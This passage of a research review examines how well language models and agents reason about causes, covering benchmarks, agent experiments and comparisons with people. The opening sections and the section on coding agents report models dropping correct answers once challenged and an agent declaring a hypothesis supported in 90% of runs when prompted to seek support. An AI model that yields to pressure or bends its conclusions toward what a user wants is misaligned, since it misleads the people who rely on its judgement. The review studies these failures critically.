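| GPT-5.2 | 87.8% | 84.5% | 12.7% |

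Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 96.7%, which is too high to be luck, so it could evidently tell good claims from bad ones. After its answers were challenged once, its score fell well below the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-3.5's score rose, but mostly because it changed all its wrong answers, and changing a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question makes it right.

In *RAudit*, models abandoned correct answers under pressure in 30.1% of causal cases but only 2.1% of school mathematics problems. Causal judgement may be unusually fragile, or the causal answers may simply be harder to check. A model can redo a sum when a user suggests a wrong number, but it can't check a claim about what caused an event in a story the same way.

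Hiroshi Okumura tested newer models in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*. In May 2026 he gave GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Claude models (Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6) six business scenarios about adopting AI, each in an academic and a practical version. An answer counted as cautious if it named a specific threat to the causal conclusion, such as a confounder. In the academic version, 92% to 100% of each model's answers were cautious, compared with 7% to 18% in the practical version, where a manager wanted advice. When Okumura added "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships", the share of cautious answers rose to between 73% and 100%.

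The drop is less striking than it appears, because most of the practical prompts left out the evidence as well as the academic tone. One academic prompt gives a correlation of 0.61 between firms' investment in AI and their staff cuts, then asks whether AI causes the cuts. The practical version mentions no data and asks how to structure a proposal that presents AI as a way to reduce staff. Each version ran in a separate session, so the model had not seen the correlation when it answered the practical one. Only one of the six practical prompts repeated its statistic, that reports took 40% less time to write after a firm adopted AI, and it asked how to judge this. In that scenario, 34 of 40 answers were cautious, compared with 1 of 200 in the other five.

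The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a practical setting from the effect of leaving out the data and the question. Giving both versions the same figures and changing only the final request would separate them. The proposal to cut staff rests on an unproven causal assumption, which a careful consultant would probably point out. The experiment still shows that the models could raise such doubts when prompted by one neutral sentence, but almost never did so unasked.

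As with GPT-4's two scores on MATH, a low score under one set-up doesn't prove that the ability is missing. It is just as easy to read too much into a high score. Benchmark questions are usually explicitly about causes, as Okumura's academic prompts were, so scores could approach 100% while the advice people get in everyday use hardly changes.

### People as the standard

People make causal mistakes too, and psychologists have studied some of them closely. Suppose a car starts unless its battery is flat or its tank is empty, and each fault has an independent 10% chance of being present. When the car fails to start, the chance that the tank is empty rises to 53% (0.10 / 0.19). If the battery turns out to be flat, that chance drops back to 10%, because the battery already accounts for the failure. This drop is an example of explaining away, which CLadder also tests, and it occurs because the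 failure to start is a collider.

People usually adjust too little. They also tend to treat the two causes as linked when they know nothing about the effect, as if a flat battery made an empty tank more likely.

*Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki et al., 2025) tested four language models on collider problems that undergraduates had answered in an earlier experiment. GPT-4o showed the strongest explaining away, Claude 3 showed at least some, and GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro showed none. *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025) extended the comparison to 30 models, of which 27 showed explaining away and 24 showed more of it than people did.

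A model could have picked up the pattern from textbooks, where explaining away is a standard topic. A follow-up, *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026), therefore replaced familiar content with abstract terms and added irrelevant text. Answers from smaller and older models shifted noticeably, but those from newer, larger ones such as Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed. Most models didn't share the human biases, even though they had learned mainly from human writing. The newer models' stable answers are good evidence that they apply a general rule to colliders, but the three studies covered no other causal structure.

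One mistake about a confounder doesn't prove that a model can't reason causally, any more than it would for a student. A standard for "genuine" causal reasoning that allowed no errors would exclude most people. Beating students at collider problems doesn't prove a general ability either, since people remain far ahead on METER's counterfactuals. Relative to people, models seem to do best when the problem sets out a small causal structure and worst when they have to extract it from a passage.

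### How old the verdicts are

Each of these findings applies to particular models:

| Study | Models tested |
|---|---|
| Dettki and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3, Gemini Pro |
| Dettki | 30 models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
| *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* | Several generations, including Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Chang and Geng, *RAudit* | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
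| Chang and Geng, *Epistemic Regret Minimization* | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-5.2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Geng and colleagues | The same six, plus GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in some tests |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Pro, Llama 3.3, several Qwen3 models |
| *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

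Only Okumura tested models released in 2026. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found that such delays are normal in academic research. It examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in medicine, law, programming, education and scientific reasoning. For each paper, it used Epoch's capability index to compare the best model tested with the best model publicly available at the time of testing.

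The median paper was 10.45 points behind, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year. At the index's recent pace of 14 points a year, 10.45 points is about nine months of progress. Most papers don't say when they ran their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the date. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was 3.5 points, or about three months. Researchers who report their test dates may be more careful than most, but the difference suggests that the larger figure partly reflects the estimated dates.

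By this measure METER is fairly up to date. When it appeared in April 2026, the best model it tested, Gemini 3 Pro, was 5.5 points below the record on the index. But Li and colleagues conclude that "LLMs" in general seem to lack robust causal reasoning in context. In their audit, Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts similarly draw conclusions about AI as a whole. Readers may then apply these conclusions to models that nobody had tested.

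A gap in the index doesn't show that a finding is wrong, and Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any of the evaluations. A newer model can score lower than an older one, as GPT-5.2 did when it hedged and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when it gave in under pressure. The settings can matter as much as the model's age. Reasoning mode made a 15-point difference to GPT-5.2's score on CLadder, but only 21% of the full papers on models with such a mode disclosed whether it was on.

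## Agents that must collect causal evidence themselves

METER's passages and CLadder's questions contain all the evidence a model needs. People who investigate causes for a living usually start with less, such as an uninterpreted data file or a malfunctioning machine. Several recent tests put language models in this position.

### Traps in a data file

Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, gave ten language models data files of more than 500 rows and asked the models about causes and effects in the data. Their benchmark, CausalPitfalls, covers 15 challenges, including Simpson's paradox and selection bias like that in the hospital-admissions example. The team simulated the data, so it knows the true effects.

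Every challenge has five versions of its question. In the Simpson's paradox challenge, the easiest version names the confounder and tells the model to adjust for it, while the hardest asks only whether the treatment affects the outcome.

Under direct prompting, the model gets the raw data and must answer without writing code. Under code-assisted prompting, it sees the column names and ten sample rows, writes a Python program to analyse the file and interprets the output. In a third version, the model can also correct a program that crashes. GPT-4o marks the answers against a checklist. On 150 sample answers, its marks differed from those of statistics PhD students by an average of 11% of the maximum mark.

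| Model | Direct | With code | With code and one correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 40.7% | 43.0% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.2% | 37.3% | 38.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.2% | 29.4% | 30.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 14.4% | 7.7% | 17.6% |

Code helps most when a calculation can show why the obvious answer is wrong. On Simpson's paradox questions, it raised o4-mini's score from 47% to 76% and GPT-4.1's from 26% to 62%. Without code, a model has to tally hundreds of rows unaided, so a low score is weak evidence about its causal reasoning. Code did not help o4-mini on counterfactual questions, where the model scored 19% without code and 17% with it.

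Mistral-7B's score almost halved when it used code because its programs often crashed. With one chance to correct them, it scored higher than it had when answering directly. Without the last column, its programming errors would have looked like a weakness in causal inference.

With code, o4-mini's score fell from 57% on the easiest questions to 33% on the hardest. Part of this drop is probably because the model fails to notice a trap without a hint. But some checklists also give points for discussing statistical significance, which the model isn't asked to do when a question has no hints.

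In a separate experiment, Du and colleagues changed only the name of a drink. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash called "HealthPlus" beneficial and "UltraSugar" harmful whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the drink beneficial in all four combinations of name and true effect. All three models were therefore right in two of the four cases, although only GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the name.

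The models also misread real data on Dutch research grants. They reported either Simpson's paradox or bias against women, whereas Du and colleagues attribute the differences to chance. People can make the same mistake, since the data came from a published study whose title states that gender contributes to funding success.

### Designing a study

*InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can design a study to measure a policy's effect. The model reads about the policy and its setting but gets no data. It has to choose a method, define the groups to compare, pick the variables and state the assumptions. The reference answers come from 744 published social-science studies, and the main test uses the 74 from 2025 to reduce contamination.

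The most common method is difference-in-differences. Suppose one province cuts a tax and its output grows from 100 to 110, while a similar province without the cut grows from 100 to 104. The estimated effect of the tax cut is the extra 6, assuming both provinces would otherwise have grown equally.

GPT-5.1 had the highest overall score of the models working alone, 0.578 out of 1, but chose the published method only 49.3% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 chose it most often, 54.1% of the time. A model that always chose difference-in-differences, the method used in 42 of the 74 studies, would have scored higher than both on this component, with at least 57%.

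The models may be poor at choosing methods, but the marking may also be too narrow. Researchers can often study one policy in several valid ways, and a sound design loses marks if it differs from the published one. Having economists work from the same descriptions and scoring their designs would show how much the narrow marking lowers scores.

Shi and colleagues also built a harness, STRIDES, in which seven agents propose a theory, choose a method, invent mock data, run code and criticise the result. STRIDES raised GPT-5.1's overall score to 0.665. The score for naming the outcome variable rose from 66% to 97%, but the score for choosing the method rose only from 49.3% to 51.5%. The paper places the grader outside the system that writes the designs, but elsewhere describes the grader's scores as part of a loop that improves STRIDES. If the agents saw those scores, the reported gains are too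 high.

### Repairing a greenhouse

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) lets agents run experiments. In the main part of the benchmark, ACED-REPAIR, a production system's output has dropped, and the agent has to find the cause and recommend a fix. The agent can measure 400 units as they currently run, or set any combination of controls on a fresh batch of 400. It can also run Python on the data collected so far. It is limited to 15 experiments and 32 turns.

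Each simulated world has about 25 controls and 26 measurable signals. A few controls, called levers, act on the cause of the problem. Others only relieve symptoms, do harm or have no effect. Trying every control separately in both directions would take about 50 experiments. An agent can change several at once, but then a harmful control may hide the benefit of a useful one.

In one world, a greenhouse is producing too little. Its irrigation system delivers about 12.1 pulses of water a day, but the best setting is 25.6. This causes a nutrient problem, which the agent can't observe and which damages the leaves. The agent can measure the dead leaf tissue, a marker of the hidden cause. Canopy temperature and soil moisture also correlate with yield, but only because both depend on when the crop was planted, a confounder the agent can't see. Three treatments reduce the leaf damage without removing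 its cause, and three other controls lower the yield at high doses.

Setting irrigation to 25.6 pulses raises the yield of a typical unit from about 690 to 1,040 grams per square metre a week. The benchmark scores a recommended fix by its share of the best possible improvement:

benefit = (result with the fix − result with no change) / (result with the best fix − result with no change)

If yield is the true objective, a setting that produced 950 grams would score 260/350, or 0.74. The pass mark is 0.9, which requires about 1,005 grams. An agent can therefore identify the right control and still fail because it didn't find the right dose.

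The agent must also name the marker, list the misleading correlates and state whether each lever helps or harms. It must score at least 0.8 on this causal account, and the benchmark accepts a repair only if both parts pass.

Memory of real greenhouses doesn't help, because the generator assigns the controls' roles at random, and irrigation might do nothing in another generated world. This prevents the kind of recall that affected the Tübingen pairs, but it also means the agent can't use background knowledge to decide what to test first, as a scientist normally would.

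### Where the investigations stop

Twelve models each tried 54 worlds, six for each of nine causal structures. Because the researchers can simulate any experiment an agent ran, they can trace how far it got. These are the percentages from the first run of selected models:

| Model | Tested a lever on its own | Tested it in the helpful direction | Ran a working fix | Recommended a working fix | Also explained it |
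|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94 | 89 | 50 | 50 | 41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 87 | 44 | 50 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 54 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 67 | 59 | 15 | 15 | 4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15 | 13 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Over three runs, the average share of accepted repairs was 43% for Astra, 32% for Sol and 17% for Opus.

Agents that ran a working fix recommended it 95% of the time, so they rarely failed to act on the evidence. They had more trouble choosing what to test. Llama 4 Maverick seldom tested a lever, while the GPT-6 models usually found one but often missed the right dose or a second control. Agents also had trouble with inference, and only 55% of the working fixes came with a correct causal account.

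Every model did poorly on some causal structures. When two independent causes each explained part of the loss, no model repaired more than 6% of the worlds, because agents rarely recommended fixes for both. The models did no better when a treatment helped one subgroup and harmed another. Astra succeeded 83% of the time on worlds like the greenhouse, which have a hidden cause and a single control that affects it.

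A simple script fixed 51% of the worlds, nearly matching the best agent, Astra, which averaged 53%. The script measures one batch, ranks the controls by their correlation with output, tests the top three in both directions and then searches for the best dose. On the full set of 540 worlds, the script fixed 52.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 fixed 36.5%. The comparison isn't quite even, because the script keeps all its data in memory.

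A fix rate of about 50% therefore requires little causal understanding beyond testing a correlation before relying on it. The causal account is better evidence of understanding, and the script did poorly on it.

As with ARC-AGI-3, part of the score also depends on what the harness lets a model remember. On each turn, an agent sees only its latest result and the notes it wrote on the turn before, though it can use code to look up old data. With the full conversation available, Astra's accepted repairs rose from 41% to 56% and Qwen3.8-27B's from 4% to 19%, while Sol's didn't change. These 15-point gains are only rough estimates of the effect because single runs are noisy. Sol's share was 43%, 22% and 31% in three runs under identical conditions.

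### When the question says what to look for

In ACED-QUERY, the other part of the benchmark, the agent receives a causal question to answer. For example, it may have to find an intervention that detects a disorder earlier without producing more false alarms. The agent can request observations or experiments but has only four turns.

Claude Opus 5.5 got 94% of the 70 main tasks right in its best harness, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 90%, but Gemini failed almost completely at repairs. Unlike question-and-answer benchmarks, this kind of test can show that a model uses causal evidence well when someone else has defined the problem but can't investigate a problem of its own.

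The GPT-6 models show the opposite pattern, largely because of the harness. Astra scored 77% with one prompt and access to code, but 41% in a modular harness that split the work into planning, analysis, interpretation and experimental design. Opus got its best result in that same modular harness. Testing only with the modular harness would have suggested that Astra, the best model at repairs, could hardly use causal evidence.

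The ACED-QUERY scores should also be compared with a high baseline, since models scored between 38% and 58% on a slightly larger set of tasks without seeing any data. Chen and colleagues found no sign that models could infer answers from variable names, but they checked questions about causal structure, whereas most of the main tasks ask for decisions. In those tasks, a model may be able to guess from the name of an expanded screening panel that it detects disorders earlier.

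Agents failed to use evidence more often here than in the repairs. When they had no turn limit, agents had gathered enough evidence for the right answer in 35% of their failed attempts.

### People and models as experimenters

To study how people choose experiments, psychologists have long used a machine that lights up when certain objects are on it. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave 306 adults and six language models a version with four objects. In the model trials, two objects were causes. Either cause switches the machine on under the "any" rule, while the "all" rule requires both.

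Counting every set of objects under both rules gives 32 hypotheses. An on-or-off result can at best halve the number, so a perfect experimenter would need about five tests. These are the shares that found both the right objects and the right rule:

| | "Any" rule | "All" rule |
|---|---|---|
| People choosing their own tests | 94% | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 96% | 63% |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 100% | 33% |
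| DeepSeek's chat model | 46% | 4% |

GPT-5 did better than the average person. When it succeeded under the "all" rule, it needed about as many tests as people did (10.4 against 11.2). Samiei and colleagues emphasise that models still lag behind the top human explorers, but they define that group as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten it on accuracy.

The human experiment also separated choosing evidence from interpreting it. Under the "all" rule, 69% of people who chose their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched tests another participant had chosen. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's, and only 12% succeeded.

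### Redoing published analyses

Real research data rarely come with a known causal answer, but agents can be compared with researchers who analysed the same data. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) draws on a project in which 73 research teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Two coding agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, each did the same task 20 times. The paper compares these runs with a random sample of 20 human teams.

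| | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of estimates | 15.9 | 52.9 | 17.9 |
| Significantly negative | 22.1% | 19.3% | 23.4% |
| Not significant | 58.5% | 76.8% | 60.8% |
| Significantly positive | 19.4% | 3.8% | 15.8% |

Most estimates in all three groups showed no clear effect. This agreement suggests the agents were competent, but it doesn't prove that anyone measured the causal effect correctly. The agents could also search the web, where the human teams' results had been available for years.

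The agents' conclusions were less reliable than their estimates. Claude Code judged the hypothesis supported in 10% of its normal runs. When the prompt told it to look for supporting results, the share rose to 90%, although its estimates hardly changed. It had left out the rule for deciding from the estimates whether the hypothesis was supported.

Giving the agents anti-immigration views, by contrast, changed their methods but not their overall estimates or verdicts. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) found that agents assigned different beliefs could reach opposite conclusions from the same data, and a majority of human experts approved 78% of the agents' reports. The two studies' results differ on how easily a belief in the prompt changes an agent's conclusions, but both show that an analysis can look competent without its conclusion being trustworthy.

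Even without such instructions, agents analyzing the same data can reach different conclusions. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), independent runs often led to opposite conclusions about the same hypothesis. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) had 150 Claude Code agents test six hypotheses about stock trading, at a total cost of $1,558. The agents disagreed about as much as human teams had but tried a narrower range of methods. A single agent's analysis is therefore a poor guide to what the data support, as is a single human team's.

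Alizadeh and colleagues also asked the agents to reproduce 72 published figures from the original immigration study. Both agents did so almost perfectly when given the original code. When given only the description of the methods, they matched the direction and statistical significance of 69% to 78% of the figures but almost never the exact numbers. The mismatches reflect gaps in the documentation more than weak reasoning. For example, the paper hadn't explained how to handle the income value 999,996, which meant "no answer". *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) reports that agents produced usable results for at least 92% of 48 social-science papers. Their success depended heavily on reading and programming.

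### Separating causal reasoning from other skills

An agent can fail to repair the greenhouse because it forgot an earlier result, wrote faulty code, searched too coarsely for a dose or mistook a confounded correlation for a causal effect. Only the last is clearly a failure of causal reasoning. Chen and colleagues trace each investigation, but acknowledge that they would need further controlled experiments to attribute failures to causal reasoning, statistics or search.

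One such experiment would copy the design that Samiei and colleagues used with people. Researchers could give Claude Opus 5.5 the full record of Astra's 15 experiments and ask it for a fix. If Opus then did as well as Astra, its main weakness would be choosing experiments. If it still did worse, it would be interpreting the evidence less well.

To measure how much tools help, *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (2026) runs the same models with raw data and with ready-made statistical functions, in each case with and without the ability to intervene. If the functions close the gap to a standard algorithm, the model lacked statistical or programming skill. The benchmark also includes a random baseline that is given only the number of variables. Scores close to this baseline aren't evidence of reliable causal discovery, even if the agent's explanations sound sensible.

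Neither experimental control isolates the causal part of the task. That would require a second version of each world with the same controls, doses, memory limits and software but no confounding, so that the control most strongly correlated with output really was the right one. Better programming or memory in a new model should then raise its scores on both versions, while better causal reasoning should mainly raise its score on the confounded one. ACED's nine structures are only a rough substitute. Astra fixed 83% of the worlds like the greenhouse and 56% of those where confounding reversed the apparent direction of an effect, but the structures also differ in other ways, and each percentage comes from 18 attempts.
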